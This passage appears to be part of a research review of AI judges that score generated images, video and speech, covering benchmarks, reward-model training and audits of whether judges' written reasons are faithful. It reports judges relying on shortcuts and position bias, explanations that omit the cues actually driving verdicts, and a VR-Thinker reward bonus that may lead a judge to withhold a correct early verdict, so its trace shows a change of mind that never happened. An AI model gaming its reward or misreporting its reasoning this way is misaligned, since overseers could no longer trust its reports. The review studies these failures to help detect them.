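| Human preferences (ImageReward) | 56.6 | 66.8 | +10.2 |
| Visual understanding, average of eight tests | 89.4 | 76.5 | −12.9 |
| Noticing an added object or attribute | 98.3 | 79.9 | −18.5 |
| Noticing swapped attributes | 95.7 | 72.1 | −23.5 |
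| Relative position (WhatsUp) | 97.0 | 85.9 | −11.0 |
| Counting (CountBench) | 85.9 | 87.2 | +1.2 |

Su and colleagues blame the training data for the decline. The two images in an ordinary preference pair usually differ in style and visual defects as well as in how well they match the prompt. A model can often pick the winner from its style, so training does little to reinforce counting objects or tracking which one is red.

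They tried several standard ways to prevent forgetting on a smaller VLM with 2 billion parameters. Updating only a small number of parameters preserved slightly more visual understanding but lowered preference accuracy. Averaging the trained model's parameters with the original ones didn't help.

HPSv3 produces its score through a new output layer, but a VLM can also be asked whether an image is a good picture of the prompt, with the probability of "Yes" as its score. When the researchers trained that probability directly, the model's visual understanding declined only slightly, but its preference accuracy was 2 points lower.

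Judges that write reasoning traces may lose visual understanding during preference training, but this is an inference from HPSv3. They also give their verdicts as text, so the result with "Yes" suggests that their loss could be smaller. UnifiedReward-Think improved by 14.6 points at catching false statements about images, although its training data included text answers about images as well as preferences between generated images. A direct test would ask a judge the same visual questions before and after preference training, and count the false claims in its traces both times.

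### Same image, two prompts

The remedy that Su and colleagues propose, CrossPairs, uses their test format as training data. Each example has one image and two prompts, and the model learns to score the correct prompt higher. The reason this helps is easiest to see by splitting the reward for image $x$ and prompt $c$ into two parts:

$$r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$$

The first part, $a(x)$, is the image's average reward over all prompts, which reflects its general appeal. The second, $m(x,c)$, is whatever depends on the match between image and prompt. In an ordinary pair, the Bradley-Terry formula depends on the difference between a winning image $x_w$ and a losing image $x_l$:

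$$r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c) = \big[a(x_w) - a(x_l)\big] + \big[m(x_w,c) - m(x_l,c)\big]$$

Training can increase this difference through either bracket. With one image and two prompts, $c_w$ and $c_l$, the appeal of the image cancels out:

$$r(x,c_w) - r(x,c_l) = m(x,c_w) - m(x,c_l)$$

People preferred the image of three red cups on a bare table to the one with four cups and a window. If a model starts with equal scores for both images and learns to add two points for a bare table, its probability of picking the right image rises from 0.5 to 0.88 without any counting. If the model instead scores the first image against the prompts "three red cups" and "four red cups", the bare table adds two points to both scores and the probability stays at 0.5. The model can then improve only by learning something about the number of cups.

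These pairs need no new images or human ratings. Su and colleagues made about 37,000 of them from existing datasets of visual questions by swapping the colours of two objects, reversing "left" and "right", or changing a count by one. They mixed these with about 120,000 ordinary preference pairs and trained a 2-billion-parameter VLM to give scores. The model reached 66.3 percent on ImageReward, close to HPSv3's 66.8, and scored much higher than HPSv3 on tests of visual understanding. Part of that advantage may arise because the training pairs have the same format as the tests and cover similar skills.

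The results with image generators are a more independent check. GenEval tests whether a generator produces the right objects in the right colours, positions and numbers. When the reward model picked the best of several generated images, GenEval scores were on average 4.0 percent higher than with other reward models. The lead over the closest competitor was smaller. With 50 images per choice, CrossPairs reached 64.5 percent against 62.4 on the generator SD-Turbo, and 78.1 against 75.7 on FLUX.1-Schnell. When reinforcement learning trained the generator on the model's scores, the average advantage was 5.5 percent. The training prompts came from ordinary users and not from GenEval, so the generator was not trained on the test itself.

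The model writes no reasoning traces, so none of this measures grounding, but the same pairs would make a simple test for a judge that writes them. The judge would see the image of three cups twice, once with the prompt "three red cups" and once with "four red cups". Its verdict should change, but it should count three cups both times. If it counts four the second time, it is copying the prompt instead of looking at the image.

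### Locating flaws before describing them

*ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve a judge's attention to detail with a sequence called "look-think-predict". The judge, a VLM trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, first locates possible flaws, then writes its reasoning, and finally scores the image for plausibility, prompt adherence, aesthetics and overall quality. It also produces heatmaps that highlight the parts of the image that look implausible or don't match the prompt.

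The location of an error is easier to check than a written description of it. If the judge reports a sixth finger and highlights the hand, a person can see at a glance whether it is right, and a program can compare the highlighted area with one that people marked. If the judge reports a problem with a blue cup, it has to highlight one, so a made-up cup is easy to spot. Highlighting works less well for missing objects, such as a fourth cup that the prompt asked for, because no part of the image shows the error.

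Guo and colleagues report that using ImageDoctor as the reward improved generation quality by 10 percent over scalar reward models. The heatmaps can also show the generator which regions to fix, which a single score can't do. The improvement may come from this more detailed feedback, so it isn't evidence that the written reasoning is true. Locating a flaw first also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning uses the location. In the question-answering models that Liu and colleagues tested, replacing the selected region hardly changed the answers. A test of whether ImageDoctor's reasoning depends on its flaw locations would be to replace them with wrong ones and check whether its text and scores change to match.

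## Comparing verdicts and reasons with human judgment

Even if a judge's reasoning is true and determines its verdict, people may prefer the other image, or the same image for a different reason. Most published scores cover only the verdict.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

Because people disagree about which output is better, even an ideal judge can't reach a preference accuracy of 100 percent.

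Suppose 70 percent of people prefer image A and 30 percent prefer image B. A judge that always picks A matches a randomly chosen person 70 percent of the time, and no judge can do better. Two randomly chosen people agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. A judge can therefore score higher than a person by predicting the majority preference, even if it detects nothing that people miss. This may be why Gambashidze and colleagues' best judge slightly outscored a single human on ImageReward's test set.

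Collecting more votes on each pair raises the ceiling on a judge's score. The majority of three people would favour A 78 percent of the time, so the ideal judge would score 78 percent on such pairs. Benchmark developers can also raise the ceiling by discarding pairs on which people disagree.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) used both methods. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: text-to-image generation, image editing, interleaved generation (text mixed with images, as in an illustrated guide) and reasoning about images.

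For the first three tasks, nine VLMs judged every candidate pair in both orders. The team discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90 percent of these verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators, who did not know which model had made which output, then rated their preference on a seven-point scale. The team removed pairs whose ratings varied widely, averaged near the middle of the scale, or produced a tied vote. About half of the 5,900 annotated pairs remained.

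On those pairs, the annotators agreed 95.6 percent of the time, excluding ties. Hu and colleagues compare judges against this figure, but it probably overstates how well a new annotator would do, because the pairs were selected using the annotators' own ratings. In a stricter benchmark that kept only unanimous pairs, the three annotators would agree 100 percent of the time by construction. If people in general split 70 to 30 on each of those pairs, a fourth person would agree with the unanimous label only 67 percent of the time.

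Discarding the easy pairs also removes errors that nearly all nine VLMs share, which are the errors a developer most needs to know about. In a check on about 400 pairs, the VLMs' consensus contradicted the human label on 10.5 percent of the pairs that the filter would discard.

The reasoning task uses written answers to questions about images. Three annotators checked each answer's reasoning. In every pair, the preferred answer is correct, and all three annotators found no major errors in its reasoning.

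Each judge evaluates every pair in both orders, and both verdicts count toward its accuracy. A judge that always picks the first output therefore scores 50 percent. The table gives accuracy in percent, as published in the January 2026 version.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
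| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 47.5 |

Older reward models did poorly on text-to-image pairs. ImageReward scored 54.0 percent, UnifiedReward 59.8 and HPSv3 60.2. Hu and colleagues suggest that several of these models were trained on images from much weaker generators.

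Specialized judges have since caught up with the large general models. *RubricRM* (August 2026) reports 72.0 percent on text-to-image pairs and 75.4 percent on editing for two judges with 9 billion parameters. The editing score is half a point above Gemini 3 Pro's, a difference well within the sampling error for 1,000 pairs. *Think Before You Score* (September 2026) describes another 9-billion-parameter judge that beats GPT-4.1, which had scored 65.8 percent on text-to-image pairs. Both papers list Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.9 percent on editing, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's earlier score, so the figure may not be a new measurement.

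Taking the majority of a judge's repeated verdicts hardly helps. When Hu and colleagues did this with nine verdicts per judge, GPT and Gemini models gained about one point and Qwen3-VL models did not improve. Voting corrects mistakes that a judge makes only occasionally, so most of the remaining errors must be ones it makes consistently or ones on pairs where it is close to guessing.

### MJ-Bench and the treatment of ties

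Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) built *MJ-Bench* mostly from image pairs with a known difference. To test whether judges notice visual defects, they masked a region in a picture of a person, such as a hand or face, and had an image model redraw it badly. Other pairs differ in blur. For safety, they generated one image from a harmful prompt and another from the same prompt without its most harmful words, or covered the explicit part of an existing image. For prompt adherence, a VLM searched public datasets for pairs in which one image got an object, attribute, action, position or count wrong, and people checked the selected pairs.

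The benchmark also tests for social bias by showing judges people of different ages, races and genders in the same occupation. An unbiased judge should give them all the same score.

The scores depend heavily on how the researchers treat ties. A judge that scores two images separately may give them the same score, or scores too close to count as a preference. The table shows percent accuracy from July 2024, both with ties counted as errors and with ties left out.

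| Judge | Prompt adherence: ties as errors | Ties left out | Safety: ties as errors | Ties left out | Defects: ties as errors | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 62.5 | 35.3 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 98.7 |
| Gemini Ultra | 67.2 | 69.0 | 13.1 | 95.1 | 55.7 | 96.7 |
| HPSv2.1 | 47.3 | 70.1 | 18.8 | 41.3 | 67.3 | 93.5 |

GPT-4o was never wrong about safety when it expressed a preference, but it expressed one on only about a third of the pairs. Both figures are needed to see this. Some other rows are hard to explain. Leaving out ties can't lower a judge's accuracy if nothing else changes, yet Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on prompt adherence falls from 57.1 to 55.9 percent when ties are left out.

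These judges are now mostly of historical interest. The later conference version, *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025), covers six areas instead of four, and GPT-4o still had the best average among the judges tested. Ties are still a problem, however. *Think Before You Score* excludes them from its main results for judges that score one image at a time and gives results that account for them in an appendix. In Multimodal RewardBench 2, every pair has a winner, so a tie normally counts as an error.

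Averages can also hide the effect of image order. In the 2024 study, the open VLM InternVL-Chat-V1.5 was right about prompt adherence on 75.8 percent of pairs when the better image came first and 34.8 percent when it came second. The judge was mainly responding to position, but its average of 55.3 percent looks like the score of a weak judge.

### Correct verdicts without the right reasons

A judge that guesses between two images will be right about half the time. If a judge recognized the better image in some pairs and guessed on the rest, an accuracy of 74.4 percent would mean that it recognized the better image in 48.8 percent of pairs and guessed on the other 51.2 percent. About a third of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses, and each could come with a confident explanation.

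Shortcuts are harder to detect because they repeatedly produce the right verdict. Suppose people prefer the glossier image in three-quarters of the pairs. A judge that always picks the glossier image will score 75 percent, whether or not the cup counts in its traces are correct.

Results on Multimodal RewardBench 2 are consistent with shortcuts of this kind. For text-to-image generation, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7 percent of pairs from two different generators but only 70.4 percent of pairs from the same generator. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0 and 59.1 percent. Two generators often differ in overall style and polish, and a judge can use those differences without checking the prompt. Hu and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't involve shortcuts, which is that two outputs from one model require finer distinctions. Both explanations could be true, and accuracy can't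 show how much each contributes.

The reasoning task provides clearer evidence of a shortcut. Some pairs compare an answer that includes images with one that is only text. GPT-5 was right 88.2 percent of the time when people preferred the answer with images, but 38.9 percent when they preferred the text. Gemini 3 Pro's gap was smaller, at 17.9 points. This bias would raise a judge's score on a benchmark where the better answer usually had images.

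Researchers can expose a known shortcut by building pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, or they can remove it, as CrossPairs does by keeping the image fixed. But a judge may have shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for. Comparing the judge's reasons with people's reasons is another way to look for them.

### How Rationale Consistency works

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026), Wang and colleagues introduced Rationale Consistency, a measure of how well a judge's reasons match human reasons. They studied judges of text, not images. They call it "deceptive alignment" when a judge is right for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, that term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals during training, which Rationale Consistency doesn't test.

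The human reasons come from the experts' written explanations in HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues sampled 250 comparisons in each of four areas: code, general conversation, multilingual tasks, and science and mathematics. GPT-5 combined the explanations for each comparison and split them into separate points. It kept specific faults that it could tie to the responses, merged duplicates, and dropped vague praise and contradictory remarks. The team kept comparisons with three to seven points, with an average of 4.37. They read 93 of the resulting lists and found them faithful to the original explanations.

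The judge lists its reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Every judge in the evaluation gives the same number of reasons, such as five. Another language model then compares the judge's list with the human list and scores each possible match from 0 to 1, where 1 means the judge made the same point with the same key evidence. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human point.

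In an image version of the test, people might reject image B because it has four cups instead of three, one cup has no handle and another floats above the table. If the judge writes that B has one cup too many, it earns 1 point. If it also writes that some cups are malformed, it might earn another 0.25 for either the missing handle or the floating cup, but not both. The total would then be 1.25 out of 3, or 0.42.

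Rationale Consistency is the average over all $N$ comparisons:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

Here $|H_k|$ is the number of human points in comparison $k$, and $S_k$ is the highest total that any one-to-one matching can reach. The measure is a form of recall, so it doesn't penalize false reasons. If one of the judge's other three reasons mentioned a blue cup that isn't there, the judge's score would still be 0.42.

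### What the measure reveals about text judges

Wang and colleagues tested 19 language models. Accuracy and Rationale Consistency generally rose together, but some models with similar accuracy differed widely in Rationale Consistency. o3-mini scored almost 50 percent lower than o3 on this measure, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro. Even the best models reached a Rationale Consistency of only about 0.4.

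It is hard to know how bad a score of 0.4 is, because Wang and colleagues don't report how an individual person would score. The human list combines comments from several annotators, and one annotator working alone would probably miss some of the others' points.

The scores don't seem to depend much on which language model does the matching. Replacing a Qwen3 model with DeepSeek-R1 gave almost identical results ($R^2$ of 0.983), though people might match reasons differently from both models. The ranking of judges was also similar (a rank correlation of 0.85) on 207 pairs of creative writing, where the reasons came from different annotators.

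When the researchers rewarded a judge only for matching human reasons, it gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. The table shows percent accuracy on two benchmarks of text judgments for training with their combined reward for verdicts and reasons, and for training on verdicts only.

| Judge and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
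| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

They then used the two larger judges to train a language model and tested it on Arena Hard v2. In creative writing, the model scored 69.1 percent when its judge had trained on reasons and 62.0 percent when its judge had trained on verdicts only. On hard prompts, it scored 21.2 and 19.1 percent respectively, with overlapping margins of error.

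These gains are good evidence that human explanations are valuable training data. But as with PARROT, the better judge also received human information that the other judge lacked, so its verdicts may have improved for reasons other than its better explanations. Training on the same pairs with the explanations shuffled between them would help to separate the effect of the explanations' content from the effect of a more finely graded reward.

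The judge's reasons improved much less outside the type of data it trained on. Its Rationale Consistency rose by 0.12 on HelpSteer3 but by only 0.01 on creative writing, where the new reward mostly prevented the decline that verdict-only training caused.

### Applying the measure to image judges

No published study appears to have measured Rationale Consistency for judges of generated images. Lee and colleagues had three people rate 240 rationales about persuasive images, but the raters saw the model's text first. Someone who reads a rationale saying that a window distracts from the cups may agree, even if the window didn't affect their own preference. The filter that Wang and colleagues used for RationalRewards checks whether a trace leads to the choice a human made, but it doesn't check whether the trace contains the human's reason.

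Some of the necessary data may already exist. The annotators of Multimodal RewardBench 2 wrote a short explanation for each preference. They rejected one image, for example, because it showed only five people, which didn't match the prompt. MJ-Bench includes pairs in which one image has a hand or face damaged by redrawing, so researchers already know the reason to prefer the other image. GPT-4o picked the undamaged image 97.6 percent of the time in 2024. A researcher could check how many of a judge's traces mention the damage.

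A full study would collect reasons from several people for each pair, before they read anything a judge wrote. Each person would mark the part of the image that each reason refers to, so that a complaint about a hand in image A doesn't count as a match for one about a hand in image B. The judge would write its reasons without seeing the human reasons, and a language model would match the two sets of reasons as in the text study. The matching model would only have to compare sentences and marked locations, which would avoid part of the problem that Lee and colleagues faced, where the checker misread images.

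The researchers would need a human baseline, which they could get by leaving out one annotator and matching that person's reasons with everyone else's. They would also need a chance baseline, because a remark such as "the hands look wrong" may match human complaints about many images. Matching each trace with the human reasons for a different pair would show how often this happens. The researchers would have to tally false claims separately, since the measure doesn't count them.

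The study could be fairly small and still detect a change like the 0.12 rise in the text study. If scores for individual pairs had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 300 pairs would have a standard error of 0.017.

### Whether people's reasons are a fair standard

People may not know why they prefer an image. An annotator can choose at a glance and come up with an explanation only when asked for one. If so, a judge that gives the same reasons as people may still reach its verdicts in a different way.

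This matters less when someone else can check the reason. If a person says that an image has four cups instead of three, anyone can count them, and the wrong number is a fault in the image even if the lighting was what really put the person off. The same is true of misspelled words and objects in the wrong place. For aesthetic reasons, such as "the colours feel warmer", looking at the image may confirm that the colours are warm but not that warmth makes it better.

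Researchers can also test people's stated reasons experimentally. If people say they rejected image B because of an extra cup, a researcher can remove the cup and show the pair to new people. If the new group prefers B about as often as A, the cup probably mattered. If they reject B as often as the first group did, the stated reason was at best a small part of the explanation.

Differences in taste also complicate the comparison. One person may like a bare table that another finds dull, so not every judge should be expected to give either reason. Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by dropping subjective remarks from the human lists. That leaves plenty of reasons to compare when the judges are assessing text, but it might leave none when they are assessing two well-made images of the same scene. A study of aesthetic judgments would need to keep each person's reasons separate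 and report how much people differ.

Taste doesn't explain all of the disagreement between judges and people, though. If it did, people would disagree with each other as much as they disagree with the judges. *ImagenWorld* (March 2026) compares a VLM's ratings of generated images with human ratings. The rank correlation was highest for relevance to the prompt, at 0.70, and the VLM sometimes agreed with people as closely as they agreed with each other. But for visual artifacts, people agreed with each other more than with the VLM, which was too lenient about unreadable text and misaligned layouts.

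*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (May 2026) shows a similar pattern for edited images. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83 at judging whether an edit followed the instruction, 0.60 on whether it preserved the rest of the picture, and 0.45 on visual quality. Disagreement among people may explain part of the lower score on visual quality, but that category often includes defects people can point to as well as aesthetics.

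People who agree on every fault can still weigh the faults differently. One person might accept a misspelled sign in an otherwise beautiful poster, while another might reject the poster because of it. A judge can therefore match people's reasons on spelling, counting and placement and still disagree with many of them about which image is better.

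## Judges of generated video and speech

An image judge receives the whole picture, so it could in principle check every claim in its trace. A video judge usually receives only a sample of the frames, because frames use so much of its input. In VR-Thinker, a single frame takes up about 500 tokens, more than a typical passage of the judge's reasoning. The judge may therefore describe events that happened between frames, or motion it had to infer from still pictures. A speech judge receives the whole recording, but a remark such as "the voice sounds robotic" is hard to check if it doesn't refer to a particular moment.

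### A flaw between two frames

Suppose a two-second video shows three cups on a table, and a fourth appears only from 1.1 to 1.4 seconds. A judge that samples two frames a second sees the frames at 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, which all show three cups. If the judge writes that a fourth cup appears for a moment, the claim is true, but the frames it received don't support it. The judge may have made the claim because it learned that generated videos often flicker.

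An auditor who checked a video judge's claims only against the full video would accept this sentence. The auditor also has to check each claim against the frames the judge received.

If a flaw lasts $d$ seconds and the judge samples $f$ frames a second from a random starting point, the chance that at least one frame shows the flaw is

$$P(\text{seen}) = \min(1,\; f d)$$

A judge that samples two frames a second misses a flaw lasting 0.3 seconds 40 percent of the time. Otherwise, the flaw appears in only one sampled frame, which is enough to notice an extra cup but not a cup that jerks backwards, since that takes at least two frames. Sampling four frames a second would always catch the flaw at least once, and eight would always catch it at least twice.

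Two frames a second is a realistic rate for a video judge. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses it, and the clips in its dataset last one to six seconds.

### Shifting and shuffling the frames

An auditor can test for guessing by shifting the sampled frames by a quarter of a second, to 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 seconds, so that the third frame shows the fourth cup. Suppose that over many runs the judge reports an extra cup in 80 percent of traces when a frame shows it and in 30 percent when none does. With random starting points, a frame shows the cup in 60 percent of runs. The judge would then report a cup it could see in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent of all traces and a cup it could not see in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percent, so a fifth of its correct reports would have no evidence in the frames.

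Shifting the sample also changes other details, such as the position of the hand. The auditor can control for this by repeating the shift on a copy of the video without the extra cup, where the shift should not change the rate of reports.

An auditor can test a judge's claims about motion by changing the order of the frames. If the judge writes that a hand pushes a cup to the right, it should write "to the left" when it gets the same frames in reverse, and its count of the cups should not change. If its description of the movement stays the same, the judge probably took it from the prompt or from a single frame. The auditor can also shuffle the frames randomly, which makes the cup jump around, so a good judge should lower its score for motion. Another test is to repeat one frame throughout, so that any motion described in the trace is invented. If the frames carry timestamps, the auditor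 has to reassign them, or the judge could work out the original order.

A judge that passes these tests can still be wrong about motion if it samples too few frames. For example, a fan that turns twice a second looks still when the video is sampled at two frames a second.

### Letting the judge ask for more frames

VR-Thinker starts with eight evenly spaced frames and can request others. Some videos on the benchmark VideoGen-RewardBench have about 173 frames, so the initial sample includes roughly one in 22. After each round of reasoning, the judge writes a provisional verdict with a confidence level and then requests more frames or finishes. To save space, VR-Thinker removes the requested frames from its input after a set number of rounds (one by default), so it has to summarize them in words.

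Once a requested frame is removed, it can affect the verdict only through the summary the judge wrote while it could see the frame. For those frames, the design provides the mediation that PARROT's objective does not enforce. But if the judge miscounts the cups in its summary, it can't correct the mistake without requesting the frame again.

Wang and colleagues trained VR-Thinker in the same three stages as UnifiedReward-Think, starting with 1,200 traces from GPT-4o. They kept a trace only if its overall verdict and its verdicts on all three dimensions matched the human labels. In the GRPO stage, they added a bonus for each improvement between successive provisional verdicts. If $r_i$ is the accuracy reward that the $i$-th of $t$ verdicts would earn, the bonus is

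$$0.2\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}(r_{i+1}-r_i) = 0.2\,(r_t - r_1)$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so only the first and last verdicts matter. A judge that is right from the start gets no bonus, while one that starts wrong and ends right gets the full 0.2. The judge can gain by holding back a correct answer at first. Wang and colleagues found that a larger bonus did not improve accuracy further. They suspect that the judge stayed neutral early on because doing so earned a larger bonus later, in which case its trace would show a change in judgment that never happened.

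They also estimate how much their per-dimension rewards reduce lucky guesses. If a judge guesses among $N$ possible answers whenever it misses the key evidence, and its overall accuracy is $p$, the share of lucky answers is $(1-p)/(N-1)$. At 70 percent accuracy, this is 15 percent with three possible answers and 0.375 percent with 81. The second figure is probably too low, because a judge that vaguely prefers the first video will tend to prefer it on every dimension, and people's ratings may also favor the same video across dimensions.

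The table shows the accuracy Wang and colleagues measured, in percent and without ties, on each full benchmark and on the longest tenth of its videos.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench | Longest videos | VideoGen-RewardBench | Longest videos | MJ-Bench-Video | Longest videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think | 80.4 | 76.4 | 79.1 | 76.7 | 71.9 | 69.6 |
| VR-Thinker | 82.3 | 81.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 75.6 | 74.8 |

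VR-Thinker's lead on the first two full benchmarks is doubtful, because UnifiedReward-Think's own developers report the same scores for their judge as VR-Thinker's, 82.3 and 80.5 percent. The results on long videos are more convincing, because VR-Thinker loses less than a point on them while UnifiedReward-Think loses 2.3 to 4.0 points, as one would expect if extra frames help when the first eight miss something.

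In an experiment close to the re-sampling test, Wang and colleagues gave the judge random frames from the same video instead of the ones it had requested, and its accuracy clearly fell. The judge's choice of frames therefore matters, although some of the drop may have come from confusion over frames it hadn't requested. The experiment measured verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the judge described the frames correctly.

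### Reasons for flaws the teacher may not have seen

VideoScore2 was trained on rationales that Claude Sonnet 4 expanded from human comments. Fifteen annotators scored generated videos from 1 to 5 on visual quality, prompt adherence and physical plausibility, and added a short comment on each. Claude received sampled frames and the comments, but not the scores, and wrote a full rationale with its own scores. If an annotator commented on a flaw that appeared only between the sampled frames, Claude had to elaborate on a flaw that was missing from its input, and a judge trained on that rationale can learn to describe flaws that are missing from its own input.

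He and colleagues compared 14,853 of Claude's scores, covering 4,951 videos, with the human scores. The scores matched in 32 percent of cases, differed by one point in 52 percent, by two in 14 percent, and by more in 3 percent. When the difference was one point, the team kept the human score. When it was two, they used the average, which neither the annotator nor Claude had given. When it was larger, they sent the whole entry back to Claude.

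GPT-5-mini then edited the rationale to fit the final score, for example by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur". This helps sufficiency by making the text consistent with the score, but the description of the blur is now based on the score rather than on how the video looks.

The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter VLM on about 27,000 such examples, then trained it with GRPO, using a reward that depended only on how close the three scores were to the labels. They also trained a version on the scores without rationales, a control that PARROT lacks. The table compares the two versions before GRPO, in percent.

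| Benchmark | Task | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore-Bench-v2 | Scoring | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | Scoring | 59.1 | 66.9 |
| VideoPhy2 | Scoring | 21.8 | 30.0 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | Preference | 54.7 | 50.8 |
| T2VQA-DB | Preference | 58.6 | 52.4 |

Rationales raised the judge's performance by about eight points on every scoring benchmark but lowered it by four to six points on the preference benchmarks. He et al. conclude that rationales make the judge more robust, but the average gain on the four benchmarks from outside their dataset is only 1.4 points.

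Ties may explain the split. The judge scores one video at a time, and two videos count as tied if their scores differ by less than 5 percent of the scale. If writing reasons narrows the range of scores, as it did for the text judges that Wang, Zhang and Choi studied, more pairs will tie. Ties do lower accuracy here, since rounding the finished judge's scores to whole numbers reduced its accuracy on T2VQA-DB from 50.6 to 30.2 percent.

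He et al. had people check whether the judge's analyses were accurate, but their main results don't include an error rate. *Think, then Score* (2026) describes a later video judge, DeScore. Its developers train the reasoning and the score with separate objectives because they think learning both in one chain of text makes training unstable.

### Speech judges and the moment of a fault

Developers of speech judges have also taken reasoning from people and from teacher models. According to *CoTTAGE* (2026), the QualiSpeech dataset was the first to collect justifications written by people. For *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 99,000 pairs of synthetic recordings and asked people which recording in each pair sounded more natural. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the teacher, having it write a reasoning trace for each pair in a training set of about 42,000. They used the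 traces whose verdict matched the human one for supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter audio model, and trained it on the remaining pairs using GRPO with a reward based only on the verdict.

The test set contains 1,000 pairs on which all annotators agreed. The expressive part includes emotional, accented and whispered speech. Accuracy is in percent.

| Judge | Regular speech | Expressive speech | All |
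|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 77.5 | 69.5 | 72.7 |
| Reasoning judge after fine-tuning | 77.8 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| Reasoning judge after GRPO | 79.0 | 76.0 | 77.2 |

All three models learned from the same human preferences, and the finished reasoning judge leads the scalar model by 4.5 points, mostly because of its results on expressive speech. This is better evidence that reasoning helps than most comparisons between image judges. But only the reasoning judge also learned from Gemini's text, and Zhang and colleagues' main results don't include the same judge answering without a reasoning trace.

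They describe its traces as "largely self-consistent and moderately faithful", and acknowledge that they did no large-scale human check. They also note that their labels cover whole utterances, although a recording can sound natural except for one word. Training on such labels does little to teach a judge where the fault is. If the judge criticizes the pacing of a ten-second clip, a listener has to search the whole clip for the pause at fault.

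*REAL* (2026) addresses this by training a judge on reports that tie observations to timestamps. Several models analyse each recording and then deliberate over their disagreements. The resulting judge beat the model it started from by 16.0 and 11.4 points on two sets of pairs, though higher accuracy doesn't show that the timestamps are right. An auditor could check them by inserting a click at 1.2 seconds, moving it to 2.8, and seeing whether the timestamp in the trace changes to match. In Meta's *GSRM* (2026), the judge first extracts acoustic features and then reasons from them. An auditor could compare these features with measurements of the recording.

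### Cues that speech judges leave out

In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), Huo, Mehta and colleagues ran a planted-cue test on six speech judges, five of which write explanations. No one has yet run this test on judges of generated images. They also asked 15 listeners to compare some of the same pairs of clips. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the changed clip won, counting ties as half a win.

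| Change to the clip | Judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Wordier sentence with the same meaning | 70.7 | 54.7 |
| Happy instead of neutral | 53.1 | 40.7 |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40.3 | 21.7 |

People also favoured the louder clip, but turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech itself. The preference for wordier sentences is the clearest case of a bias specific to the judges. Length alone doesn't explain it, because padding the shorter clip with silence or playing its sentence twice did not make it win.

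The explanations rarely mentioned these changes. When Huo and colleagues added a second of silence to both ends of a clip, the judge UniSRM preferred that clip only 6.9 percent of the time. If the silence decided a share $s$ of the comparisons and the rest split evenly, then $0.5(1-s) = 0.069$, so $s$ is about 86 percent, but at most 1.25 percent of the explanations contained words for silence or padding. By the same calculation, the extra 6 decibels decided about 15 percent of UniSRM's comparisons, but under 1 percent of its explanations mentioned loudness at all.

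These estimates assume that the explanations come from pairwise comparisons, since silence barely changed UniSRM's scores for single clips. The count also relies on a word list, so it would miss a judge that called the louder clip "clearer". Huo and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about what a user can read, and don't claim that the judge failed to detect the cue. Repetition was easier to notice, but the four judges they checked still mentioned it in only 6 to 28 percent of explanations.

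An explanation can also describe real features but misinterpret them. The judge from SpeechJudge was given two recordings of one speaker reading the same sentence, and it scored the neutral reading 9 and the sad one 2. It described the sad reading as flat and slow, with noticeable pauses. Huo and colleagues regard all of these as audible differences, but the judge called the reading robotic and did not mention that the speaker might sound sad.

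Training data may contribute to such stock descriptions. *SpeechQualityLLM* (2025) reports that its model kept describing background noise in nearly the same words, and its developers suspect that the templates used to create their training examples caused this repetition.

### Which image findings carry over

A trained judge also keeps most of its accuracy on video when it doesn't write reasons. UnifiedReward-Think lost less than a point. Presentation order also affects judgments of speech. In the test with wordier sentences, SpeechJudge's judge chose the second clip in 91.6 percent of the comparisons where it named a winner. Huo and colleagues averaged over both orders to keep this effect out of their results.

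There is less evidence on whether these judges rely on their stated reasoning. Huo and colleagues cite an experiment on audio question answering in which editing the rationale often changed the answer, but those models were not judging generated speech. For video, the main results of VideoScore2 and VR-Thinker don't include tests that edit the reasoning traces or plant cues. They also don't measure how many claims in the traces are false, so they don't show whether these two judges have the grounding problems found in models that explain images.

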